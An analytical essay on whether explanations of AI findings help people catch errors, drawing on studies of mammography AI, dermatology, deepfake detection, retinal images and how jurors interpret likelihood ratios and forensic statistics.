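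The team first tried to remove this advantage by adjusting statistically for whether the advice was correct, and the step-by-step group stayed ahead. They then kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, and the reasoning had no significant benefit. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with lists and 89.6% with short answers. A real benefit could have been hard to detect because those cases were fairly easy, with radiologists getting 77.6% of them right without AI. The skin experiment tests explanations more cleanly because the AI's prediction did not depend on the display.

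Even "step-by-step" explanations can come after the decision. In Spitzer and colleagues' example, the first sentence of GPT-4's response gives the diagnosis, metastatic eye cancer, and the reasons follow. Most of them repeat the patient's history, such as years of blindness in one eye. A radiologist can check these reasons against the case notes, but could not check a signal that is in neither the notes nor the visible image.

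### What deepfake studies ask people

Studies of written explanations for deepfakes have mostly measured people's preferences. *LayLens* (Narang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that marks the suspicious parts of an image, rewrites a technical explanation in plain language and generates a picture of what the original might have looked like. Fifteen people tried it on ten images each. They rated the plain-language text as significantly easier to understand (p = 0.000003) and clearer (p = 0.01) than the technical version, but their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.30). Eighty per cent said the experience made them more confident about detecting deepfakes in future.

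Because all ten images were manipulated, a participant who believed everything the tool displayed would never have been wrong. The study therefore could not show whether anyone had become better at judging images. If the tool flagged a genuine photograph by mistake, its generated "original" could be a convincing picture of a scene that never existed.

In *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) built a collection of a million real and manipulated images with written explanations, and asked people whether they preferred simple or detailed versions of the explanations. For general users, 46.5% of the choices favoured the simple version and 38.3% the detailed one. For technical users, 73.9% favoured the detailed version and 7.5% the simple one. These results are useful for designing an interface, but people can prefer an explanation without knowing whether it is true.

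The models that wrote the explanations for fakes also had the real image alongside the fake, the editing instruction, and a list of the differences. No detector has this information in actual use. It let the models describe what had changed instead of having to infer it.

After training on the collection, a model called LLaVA had an F1 score of 96%, which combines the share of fakes it caught with the share of its "fake" verdicts that were right. On images from generators absent from its training, the score fell to about 25%. The evidence in its detailed explanations also matched the reference explanations less closely, with that score falling from 0.36 to 0.20. But the readability score of its simple explanations only fell from 0.57 to 0.55, so the writing would not have warned a user that the detector had stopped working.

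### A test of judgement

Preference and confidence are poor measures of accuracy because a wrong explanation can raise both. In Kayser's experiment, participants ranked text as the best explanation and heatmaps as the worst, although text led to more mistakes when the AI was wrong. They also thought the system with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, even though the two were equally accurate. Spitzer's radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, although their results differed across formats. In the skin experiment, written reasons weakened the link between lay people's confidence and their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

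A direct test would measure how well people separate right outputs from wrong ones:

*selectivity = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted*

If an explanation raises acceptance of right outputs from 70% to 80% and of wrong outputs from 40% to 50%, selectivity, the gap between the two rates, stays at 30 points. People trust the outputs more but judge them no better. Spitzer's figures give a selectivity of roughly 60 to 64 points for step-by-step reasoning, 51 to 65 for short answers and −5 to 24 for lists. These comparisons are rough because the errors fell on different cases in each format.

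For deepfakes, researchers could run the test as follows:

1. Collect real and fake files that participants have not seen, and include many that the detector gets wrong in each direction.
2. Fix the detector's output for each file, so that every group receives the same advice.
3. Randomly assign people to see the output alone, the output with its own explanation, or the output with an equally fluent explanation that argues from irrelevant features.
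4. Record each person's judgement before and after the advice, and compare selectivity between the groups.

If the irrelevant explanation raises acceptance as much as the other one, people are responding to the presence of a reason, not its content. To learn about imperceptible detections, the researchers would also have to choose files that people judge no better than chance on their own. They would need to show each person many wrong outputs too. Xu's lay participants saw only two, which is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of people but reveals little about any one of them.

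### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

Hospitals and courts could ask people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to this order. The other half saw the AI's output first, answered, and then reconsidered after the software had hidden it. Final accuracy was almost the same in either order, for both lay people and doctors.

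Xu and colleagues nevertheless overstate their results when they call them clear evidence for letting the human go first. They point out that more people in the AI-first groups were "deferential", meaning right only on images the AI got right. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* likewise reports that early explanations increased reliance. Among lay people, the deferential share was 8.4 points higher on average in the AI-first groups, which was not statistically significant. The largest increase among doctors was 19 points, with written reasons, but each group had only about 19 doctors, so this amounts to about four people. The measure also counts doctors as deferential if they would have missed the same cases alone.

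Making a judgment before seeing the machine's advice may also have a drawback. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses, but suggestions did little once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. People who have committed to an answer may reject good advice as well as bad. The best order therefore depends on how often the machine is right and whether accepting bad advice does more harm than rejecting good advice.

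Recording a first judgement is still useful. If a juror writes down what she noticed in a video before anyone tells her that the jaw looks wrong, the explanation cannot have influenced her notes. A doctor can record the patient's symptoms and earlier scans, which may be relevant even when the tumour is invisible.

When the signal is invisible, reading the image first cannot help a mammogram reader tell correct AI detections from false ones. Suppose the AI flags 100 mammograms that all look normal, and 20 are from women with cancer. She will judge all 100 normal. If she always keeps to that judgment, she misses 20 cancers, and if she always defers to the AI, she recalls 80 healthy women. Reading the images first may make her defer less often, which would mean fewer needless recalls but more missed cancers.

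## Making a hidden signal visible, or testing it another way

If people can't see the signal in an image, software can sometimes alter the image to make it visible. People can also look for other evidence, such as a second kind of scan or the phone that recorded a disputed video. Altering the image is quicker, but the software that alters it may be wrong in the same way as the detection.

### Magnifying flaws in fake videos

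A fake face often moves slightly wrongly from one frame to the next, and viewers miss it because the movement is small or brief. *Artefact magnification* exaggerates such movements. Fosco, Josephs and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Caricatures*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. People watch three-second clips of deepfakes and paint over any area that looks unnatural. About 11 people marked each video.
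2. A neural network learns from these markings to produce a heatmap of where people are likely to see a flaw.
3. The network converts each frame of a new video into a grid of numbers describing what each part of the frame contains.
4. The software subtracts each frame's numbers from the next frame's to get the change between them. It multiplies this change by the heatmap and by a strength that the user chooses.
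5. It adds the enlarged change to the first frame's numbers and converts the result back into a picture.

Steps 4 and 5 are, in symbols:

*ê₂ = e₁ + α × A × (e₂ − e₁)*

Here *e₁* and *e₂* are the numbers for two consecutive frames, *A* is the heatmap, *α* is the strength and *ê₂* is the altered second frame. (The paper's printed equation subtracts in the other order, but its description of the network fits this version.) Suppose a value at the edge of the jaw rises from 2.0 to 2.1. With a strength of 10 and a heatmap value of 0.8, the altered value is 2.0 + 10 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 2.8, so the change is eight times as large. In the finished video, the face ripples and warps.

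Fosco's team showed people 50 difficult deepfakes and 50 real videos, with 30 people in each group. People recognised 53% of the fakes without help, 78% when a text label flagged them and 94% when the software had magnified them. Josephs, Fosco and Oliva (2024), in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, then tested about 900 people without magnification and with it, under conditions closer to ordinary browsing:

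| Viewing condition | Ordinary fakes recognised | Magnified fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit, half the videos fake | 73.3% | 95.1% |
| Only a fifth of the videos fake | 54.8% | 94.9% |
| Two-second clips | 65.3% | 94.4% |
| Heavily compressed video | 65.5% | 93.2% |
| Counting digits at the same time | 67.4% | 92.6% |

The improvement is very large, but the researchers magnified only the fakes, and participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Anyone who noticed that rippling faces were always fake could score close to 100% without examining anything else in the video.

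The experiments show that people believe a distorted face more readily than a text label. Fosco's text labels were never wrong, yet people still took more than a fifth of the labelled fakes for real. In a second experiment by Josephs and colleagues, 298 people rated each video, saw a prediction as text or as a magnified video, and could then change their rating. They changed it more often after the magnified video, and they were more accurate on the harder fakes. The predictions came from the correct answers rather than a working detector, which was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the display but left out the cases in which a detector is wrong.

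If a detector mistakes a genuine video for a fake, this format could make the error very persuasive, because the same process could exaggerate a real person's twitch or turn of the head until the face ripples too. *DeepMag* (2018) describes this problem in older magnification methods, which enlarge every movement within a chosen range of frequencies and badly distort the picture when someone moves their head. Fosco's heatmap restricts the distortion to areas that resemble flaws, but it is unknown whether this would avoid distorting a wrongly flagged face.

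Researchers could test this by magnifying every video, real or fake, at the same strength and hiding the detector's verdict. If viewers could still tell real from fake, the magnification would be showing them a difference between the videos and not just the detector's decision. *DeepRhythm* (2020) comes closer to this. Its software magnifies the changes in a face over time, including the faint colour changes caused by the heartbeat, and plots the red, green and blue in each part of the face. The paper claims that the differences between real and fake videos are easy to find on these plots. But the plots were designed for a classifier, and a juror would first need to learn what a normal one looks like.

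Fosco's method also can't help with signals that are completely invisible. The network learned where to magnify from people's markings, so it magnifies the kinds of flaws that some viewers had already noticed. It would not have learned from those markings to magnify the faint statistical fingerprint of an image generator.

### Altering a scan until the model changes its answer

Software can produce a counterfactual image from a scan that the model has classed as cancer:

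1. It sets "no cancer" as the target answer and keeps the model itself fixed.
2. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would move the model's score towards the target.
3. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction, with a penalty for moving too far from the original.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the model gives the target answer.
5. It displays the two scans together so that the viewer can compare them.

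The software is looking for the image *x′* that makes this sum as small as possible:

*error(f(x′), target) + λ × distance(x, x′)*

Here, *x* is the original scan, *f(x′)* is the model's answer for the altered scan, and *λ* sets the penalty for changing the scan. If *λ* is too low, the software may redraw half the scan, and if it is too high, the model's answer may never change.

In this plain form, the procedure often produces a faint speckle across the whole picture, which is enough to change many networks' answers but which people cannot interpret. Developers therefore add *regularisation*, extra rules that favour smooth or realistic changes, or use an image generator that can produce only plausible scans. The viewer then sees a clear difference, partly because developers chose methods that produce one.

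There is little evidence on whether counterfactual images help doctors catch a model's errors. The experiment that Ud Din and colleagues describe measured preference and trust instead. A study of eyes provides better evidence on whether altered images can teach people to see something new.

### Teaching people to recognise sex from the retina

Neural networks can tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, although ophthalmologists know of no feature that separates men's retinas from women's. The model in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* did this with an AUC of 0.93. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tried to find out what such a network uses and then teach it to people.

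They trained a network on photographs of healthy eyes and then altered photographs to strengthen its response to "male" or "female". This resembles the counterfactual method, except that the software pushed the response as high as it could instead of stopping at the smallest change that reversed the answer. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels and had a sharper, more prominent optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Heatmaps also highlighted the vessels and the disc.

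The team used these pictures only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 measurable differences that might exist between men's and women's eyes and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine were statistically significant, and five of those remained significant in another 400 photographs. Men's eyes had a greater total length of blood vessels, more branches and more branching points. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of men's retinas, and the area around the optic disc was darker in men.

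Next, the team asked 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images to pick the man's eye in each of 100 pairs of photographs. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, so both groups did about as well as chance. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the new features followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback.

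During practice, accuracy averaged about 74%. In a final test without feedback, the ophthalmologists did much better than before, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 2.63. Researchers usually consider 0.8 large.

An AUC measures how often a classifier would choose correctly between one man's eye and one woman's eye, so 74% is comparable with an AUC of 0.74. The network had scored 0.66 on one set of test photographs and 0.73 on another. After 15 minutes, people seem to have matched the network that supplied the ideas, though the comparison is rough because the photographs may have differed.

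That network was weak, however. According to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, an earlier model trained on nearly 1.8 million images reached an AUC of 0.97. Stronger models may measure the same features more precisely or use others. In an outside test, the model with an AUC of 0.93 was right on 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the centre of sharp vision. This suggests that it relied partly on the fovea, where Delavari and colleagues found no difference that held up.

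The training experiment also had no group that practised with feedback but was not told about the new features, so some of the improvement may have come from the feedback alone. If so, the result is still encouraging for training doctors, but it is weaker evidence that the altered images revealed something useful.

Similar training for deepfakes has to be updated as companies release new software, whereas the differences between men's and women's retinas don't change. AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that training people to look for flaws such as a sixth finger had limited success, but that a team at the Australian National University then taught people to recognise generated faces by their overall qualities. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, training on flaws did help, and it helped more when it covered the flaws of particular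 generators. Jurors rarely know which generator might have made a disputed image, so they couldn't choose the right training.

### Whether an altered image reveals the signal or invents one

The retinal study is unusually useful because the team checked the altered images against real eyes. The images were broadly accurate for the blood vessels but apparently wrong for the optic disc. In the first 100 photographs, men's discs were not significantly sharper or brighter than women's. They looked larger, but that difference disappeared in the next 400. A doctor who had studied only the altered images would have been as confident about the discs as about the vessels.

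The first sample was too small to rule out a slight difference in disc sharpness, and the network may have responded to sharp discs even if they were a poor guide to sex. But the procedure may also have exaggerated the discs' sharpness. Delavari's team tried several settings and kept those that produced the most interpretable pictures. That was reasonable for generating ideas, but it favours structures that people can recognise, whether or not the network uses them.

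The five confirmed differences between men's and women's eyes do not prove how the network works, because it might have been using something else. Researchers could test whether it uses these differences much as they test a heatmap, for example by removing a few vessel branches from an image and running the network again.

For a single patient, there is no set of 400 new photographs to consult. A counterfactual image may show that a faint shadow on her mammogram influenced the model, but not whether the shadow is a tumour. Training people to look for the same features as the model doesn't solve this problem, because they will tend to repeat its mistakes. If an ophthalmologist and a network both judge that an eye is a man's because it has many vessels, their agreement is little more informative than either judgment alone.

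### The history of a recording

In court, the most useful evidence about a disputed recording may lie outside the picture and sound. A file's *provenance* is the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. This includes *metadata*, information stored with the file such as the time of recording, the phone model and the software version. An examiner can compare the metadata with the phone itself, or make a test recording to see whether the phone stores it in the same way. A copy in a cloud backup or on another person's phone can help show when the recording first existed.

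None of these checks is conclusive. People can edit metadata, and messaging apps often strip it from genuine files. A *hash*, a short code calculated from the whole file, can show that two copies are identical but not that the first was genuine. Someone could use a phone to film a deepfake playing on a screen, which would produce an original file with correct metadata and false content.

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* shows how a judge can combine such evidence with what she sees. The plaintiffs, who represented themselves, asked a California court in March 2025 to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included videos that appeared to show witnesses testifying. According to Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions*, Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that someone had used generative AI to alter or create nine of the exhibits.

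Passages of her orders that legal publications have quoted show what led her to that view:

- **Appearance and speech.** She wrote that the people in the videos were monotone, did not pause where one would expect, chose odd words and "appear generally robotic", as Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* adds that the mouth movements did not match the words.
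- **Another recording of the same person.** Three exhibits claimed to show a witness named Geri Haas. In the passage quoted by EDRM, the judge contrasted two of them, which had little facial expression and looping video, with a third that seemed to capture a real interaction.
- **The witnesses.** At a hearing on 12 June, one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, mentioned that some of the people shown were dead or that she could not contact them. The judge wrote that this reinforced her suspicion.
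- **The technology.** eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) quotes the court as noting that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, arrived only with the iOS 18 operating system and required an iPhone 15 Pro or Pro Max. An older phone could not have used those features, so they could not explain anything odd in its recordings.

On 11 July the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions about the files, submit declarations and explain why she should not end the case. After a further hearing on 9 September, she dismissed it permanently.

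In these passages, the judge relied on her own observations and the plaintiffs' answers, not on a detector's score. Because the videos were poor fakes, the case is weak evidence that judges can recognise a good deepfake by watching it. The Florida students' results with well-made faces suggest that many judges could not.

Her other questions would still have been useful if the videos had looked perfect. A forger can correct a robotic voice with better software, but it is harder to produce a living witness who will confirm the words in court. When the witnesses are dead or missing, the court loses the easiest way to check the recording, but that doesn't prove forgery, since honest litigants lose touch with people too. The comparison with the third exhibit is only as reliable as the evidence that the third exhibit is genuine.

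Briefly's *Judge Horrified as Lawyers Submit Evidence in Court That Was Faked* reports that the plaintiffs asked the judge to reconsider because she had not proved that AI made the video, and that she refused on 6 November. The rules of evidence determine who has to prove authenticity, but a court can have good reason to reject a video without knowing which program made it. If the witness never spoke the words, the testimony is false whether the forger used a deepfake generator or ordinary editing software.

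### Further scans and biopsies

Doctors have better independent tests than courts do. Ultrasound records echoes from tissue, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of the breast, usually with an injected dye, shows areas with an unusual blood supply. Either can show a tumour that is invisible on a mammogram. If a scan finds something suspicious, a doctor can take a sample with a needle (a *biopsy*) for a pathologist to examine. If the biopsy finds cancer where the AI marked it, there is little doubt that the AI was right.

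A negative result is harder to interpret. Let *p* be the chance of cancer before the test, *s* the test's sensitivity and *c* its specificity. Then:

*chance of cancer after a negative test = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]*

Suppose an AI flags 100 women whose mammograms look normal, and 20 of them have cancer. An ultrasound scan with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses four of the cancers and clears 72 of the 80 healthy women. Of the 76 women it clears, four (about 5%) have cancer. If the ultrasound detects only 40% of such tumours, it misses 12, and 14% of the women it clears have cancer.

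The lower sensitivity may be more realistic for imperceptible detections. A test's published sensitivity comes mostly from tumours that some method had already found, and very small tumours are hard to find by any method. If an AI system detects tumours earlier than other tests can, those tests will tend to come back negative when the system is most useful, as well as when it is wrong. A doctor looking at an ultrasound that shows no tumour therefore can't tell whether the system found one early or made a mistake.

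A biopsy doesn't fully solve this problem. The needle removes only a few thin pieces of tissue, so the doctor needs an accurate target. If no scan shows a lump, the only target is the AI's mark, which may be in the wrong place.

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined mammograms from women who had previously had breast surgery or had markers left in the breast after a biopsy. Eighteen of the women had interval cancers. Extra MRI scans for women at high risk found nine of these cancers, eight were felt as lumps, and a chest scan revealed one by chance. The AI had given ten of the 18 an intermediate or elevated score, but it had marked the actual cancer in only three.

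### Flags that only time can settle

When other tests find nothing, doctors can wait to see whether a cancer appears. In the NHS arbitration study, there were 93 cancers among women whose flags readers had overruled, and 80 of those cancers were found only during the 39-month follow-up.

Some of those 80 cancers were probably coincidences. At the study's average rate, about 19 would have occurred even if the flags were unrelated to cancer. For the other 60 or so, the software may have detected tumours that were already there, or it may have flagged women who were more likely to develop one later.

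Studies of false alarms raised by human readers suggest that the second explanation is plausible. Mao, He and colleagues (2023) found in *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* that Swedish women had a higher rate of breast cancer for up to 20 years after a false alarm. A tumour found after 20 years is unlikely to have been on the original image. *Choice of Assessment and Subsequent Risk of Breast Cancer among Women* cites earlier research in which a woman's later risk doubled after one false alarm and quadrupled after two. It also cites a study in which cancers that doctors missed when following up the alarm could not explain all of the increase.

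AI flags also seem to be more common in women with a history of harmless breast changes. In *Effect of Benign Biopsy Findings on an Artificial Intelligence–Based Cancer Detector*, the software flagged 8.5% of women who had previously had a benign biopsy and 3.6% of healthy women who had not. Radiologists recalled 8.5% and 2.8% of the same groups. If the changes that led to those biopsies also indicate a higher risk of cancer, some of these flagged women will later develop cancer in tissue that was healthy when they were flagged.

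The NHS study is the most direct evidence on women whose AI flags were first judged false. Much of the other research starts with women who already have a diagnosis and looks back at their earlier mammograms. Moshina and colleagues, for example, found that 17 of 46 interval cancers (37%) had received the top AI score at the earlier screen, while 19 (41%) had received a low one. The 37% is the share of later cancers that the software had scored highly, but a woman with a top score wants to know how many women with that score later develop cancer. To find out, researchers also have to follow the women who don't develop it.

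A study of the software would also have to give flagged and unflagged women the same tests. If only the flagged women have an MRI scan every year, doctors will find more cancers among them, including slow-growing ones that might never have caused symptoms, and the software will look better than it is. It would also help to record the position of each mark, because a tumour that appears at the marked spot within a year or two is good evidence that the flag was right, while one that appears in the other breast ten years later is almost no evidence.

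## Judging a detector by its error rates

Someone who cannot wait years for a cancer to appear, or find the phone that recorded a video, can still ask how often the detector has been right. Its error rates help show how likely a new finding is to be correct, provided the new case resembles the ones researchers used to measure them. The calculation also requires an estimate of how likely the claim was before anyone ran the software, which the detector cannot supply.

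### From error rates to a probability

A *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a result is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a flag, it is:

*likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)*

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 90% of true cases and 5% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, then gives:

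*odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio*

If this detector screens 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer, it flags 72 of those 80 and 496 of the 9,920 without cancer. Only 72 of the 568 flags, or about 13%, are true. If a detector with the same error rates checks disputed videos, half of them fake, about 95% of its flags are true. A flag raises the odds that a video is fake, meaning the chance that it is fake divided by the chance that it is not, from 1 to 18.

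A judge seldom knows how many disputed videos are fake, so she has to estimate the starting odds from the rest of the evidence. If only one in 20 were fake, a flag from the same detector would be right about half the time.

The *prosecutor's fallacy* is to treat the likelihood ratio as the odds that the claim is true. A witness who says "this result is 18 times more likely if the video is fake" is describing the evidence. A juror who takes this to mean "this video is 18 times more likely to be fake than real" has unknowingly assumed that the odds were even before the test. In the screening example, the same mistake would turn a 13% chance of cancer into 95%.

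The same calculation can include independent evidence. A positive result from an ultrasound scan with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the scan's errors are unrelated to the detector's, a positive result would raise the flagged woman's chance of cancer from 13% to 54%. A second AI system trained on similar mammograms would add less information, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

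### When the published figures do not fit the case

The likelihood ratio of 18 applies only to cases like those in the test. If poor phone footage lowered the video detector's specificity to 80%, the ratio would fall to 4.5, and 82% of flags would be correct instead of 95%. In the Florida study, the better video detector had a likelihood ratio of only 0.97, so its flags were worthless as evidence of forgery.

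Moving the threshold also changes the ratio. These invented figures show one detector at three settings:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | True flags if 8 in 1,000 are cases | True flags if half are cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 80% | 4.85 | 4% | 83% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 18 | 13% | 95% |
| High | 60% | 99.5% | 120 | 49% | 99% |

A seller could truthfully advertise 97% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, although no single threshold achieves both. Anyone relying on a flag needs to know the detector's sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that produced it.

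Even then, using one ratio for all flags gives a score just above the threshold the same weight as a score near the maximum. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, point out this "cliff-edge effect" and recommend calculating the likelihood ratio from the measurements themselves. This requires *calibration*, adjusting a system's scores so that their size correctly reflects the strength of the evidence. A raw score of 0.9 from a deepfake detector does not usually mean a 90% chance that the file is fake.

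To calibrate a system, developers run it on cases with known answers and compare the scores of the true and false cases. One common method fits this line:

*log(likelihood ratio) = a + b × score*

They choose *a* and *b* to match the known cases. Poor calibration can mislead people badly even if the system ranks cases in the right order. Suppose the odds before the test are 1 to 10 and the correct likelihood ratio is 10. The chance that the claim is true is then 50%, but if the system reports a ratio of 100, a reader who relies on it will calculate 91%.

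Researchers often check likelihood ratios with a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

*Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over true cases + average of log₂(1 + LR) over false cases]*

Here *LR* is the likelihood ratio the system gave each case. A system that always gives a ratio of 1, which favors neither side, has a Cllr of 1, and lower values are better. For a true case, a ratio of 100 adds only 0.01 to the sum behind the first average, whereas a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7, so confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply.

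Results for a voice-comparison system called E3FS3 show how much the choice of test matters. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts* (Basu, Bali and colleagues, 2022) reports a Cllr of 0.21 on full-length recordings and 0.42 on a smaller set of 15-second extracts. When Bali, Basu and colleagues (2024) used 12 pairs of those extracts in a later paper from the same project, the Cllr rose to 0.60. The software was the same, but the team had picked pairs from across the whole range of its earlier outputs, and the selection included an unusually high share of its worst ones. Random selections of the same size typically gave 0.41.

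The recordings imitated an actual case, with a noisy telephone call on one side and an interview in an echoing room on the other. They came from forensic_eval_01, a collection made for an evaluation of voice-comparison systems across several laboratories, which *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (2023) also describes. But conditions will differ in the next case. *From understanding to justifying* lists noise, echo, language, vocal effort and the speaker's health among those that vary between comparisons. An expert therefore has to show that the test recordings were similar enough to the disputed one, and a judge can ask about this without understanding the network.

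### What the MASAI trial measured

Error rates describe a detector, but patients and health services also need to know what happens when people use it. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, and it helped them to detect suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for 105,915 women who joined in 2021 and 2022:

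| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

Assignment was random, so the two groups should have been otherwise alike. The higher sensitivity (p = 0.031) is therefore good evidence that screening with this system finds a larger share of cancers without more false alarms.

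The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anywhere from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* overstates the evidence by reporting that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, highlights a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues report those counts only descriptively.

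The rates also help explain why sensitivity rose. If the groups were equal in size and sensitivity counts only cancers found at screening or in the interval after it, screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and about 260 in the other group. There were roughly 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding about 80 more cancers at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

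A health service can reasonably adopt a process on this kind of evidence even if nobody can explain how the software recognises a tumour. An individual woman can learn much less from the trial about her own result. By the same figures, roughly 30% of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer, but those recalled included women with obvious lumps, women with faint shadows and any women whose mammograms looked normal apart from the software's mark. The chance of cancer for a woman in the last group could be far from 30%.

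The published rates also do not separate the software's errors from the radiologists'. A radiologist could dismiss a correct mark or find a tumour that the software had missed, and the trial would count only the final result. According to Hall, MASAI used version 1.7.0 of Transpara, so a hospital with a newer version would have to judge how far the results still apply.

### How jurors use likelihood ratios

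A juror who hears a likelihood ratio has to decide how plausible the claim was beforehand, then adjust that belief by the right amount. Researchers can measure the adjustment by asking for her odds before and after the testimony and dividing the second by the first, which gives her *effective likelihood ratio*. If an expert reports a ratio of 100 and the juror's odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, she has treated the evidence as about a twelfth as strong as the expert said.

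Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on how lay people understand likelihood ratios and found no clear answer on how best to present them. A common approach is to replace the number with words. On one scale reproduced in the review, any ratio from 10 up to 100 becomes "moderate support", so jurors would hear the same phrase for 18 and 95. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which a verbal statement of weak support for guilt instead moved people towards innocence.

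Non-experts can also have trouble interpreting numbers. In a fingerprint experiment cited by Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), jurors' estimates of how likely it was that the defendant had left the print did not differ significantly across likelihood ratios from 10 to 100,000.

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) looks for ways to word evidence that avoid the fallacy, and *Statistical theatre* (2026) proposes reforms to how courts communicate and evaluate statistics. Better explanations may not be enough. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025), people watched videos of an expert witness, and some of them heard the expert explain likelihood ratios. The explanation slightly increased the share of people whose effective likelihood ratio equalled the one they had heard, but it did not reduce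 the share whose answers fitted the prosecutor's fallacy.

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 738 people about a murder case in which a fingerprint linked the defendant to the victim's windowsill. Some read a likelihood ratio, and others read how many of 200 test comparisons fingerprint examiners had judged correctly. The second group's opinions varied more with the strength of the evidence, as the researchers had predicted. In a second experiment, with 499 people, people who received both kinds of information tended to discount the likelihood ratio.

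The two scales covered different ranges, so the first result does not prove that people understand error counts better. The error counts ran from 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance, to 99%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. The likelihood ratios ran from 5 to the hundreds of thousands or beyond. Someone who began with even odds that the defendant left the print should end up 50% to 99% sure, depending on the error count, but 83% to almost 100% sure, depending on the likelihood ratio. People could therefore have been partly right to respond less to changes in the likelihood ratio. But someone who began by thinking the defendant was very unlikely to have left the print should have responded strongly to changes in either.

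The share of declared matches that are correct also depends on how many of the tested pairs truly match. Ribeiro and colleagues reproduce a table from a fingerprint study in which examiners declared 412 matches and were right about 409 of them, or 99%. Half of the pairs in that study came from the same finger. If only one pair in 100 did, examiners with the same error rates would be right about 58% of the time when they declared a match. Jurors who receive such a table need to know how the researchers chose the mix of cases, or they might conclude that any declared match is 99% likely to be right.

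### Mock jurors and expert systems

In *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, Rogers and Vanderplas asked whether jurors would defer to a bullet-matching algorithm. Their 569 online participants read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only evidence was a bullet from the scene and a gun from the defendant's car. A firearms examiner declared a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Some participants also read that an algorithm had given a score between 0 and 1 that supported the examiner, such as 0.989 for the match, along with testimony from one of its developers about how it worked and its limits.

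The algorithm had no detectable effect on how reliable, credible or scientific participants considered the evidence. The study could have missed an effect, because 89% of participants rated the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two categories of a seven-point scale, leaving little room for higher ratings. Conviction rates depended heavily on the examiner's conclusion. They were 62% after a match, 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after an exclusion.

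Reassuringly, participants did not seem to mistake the match score, which is neither a probability of guilt nor a likelihood ratio, for the chance that the defendant was guilty or that his gun was involved. Many also saw that linking the gun to the crime was not the same as linking its owner to it. After a declared match, those who voted to acquit put the chance that the gun was involved at 76% on average, and the chance that the defendant was guilty at 60%.

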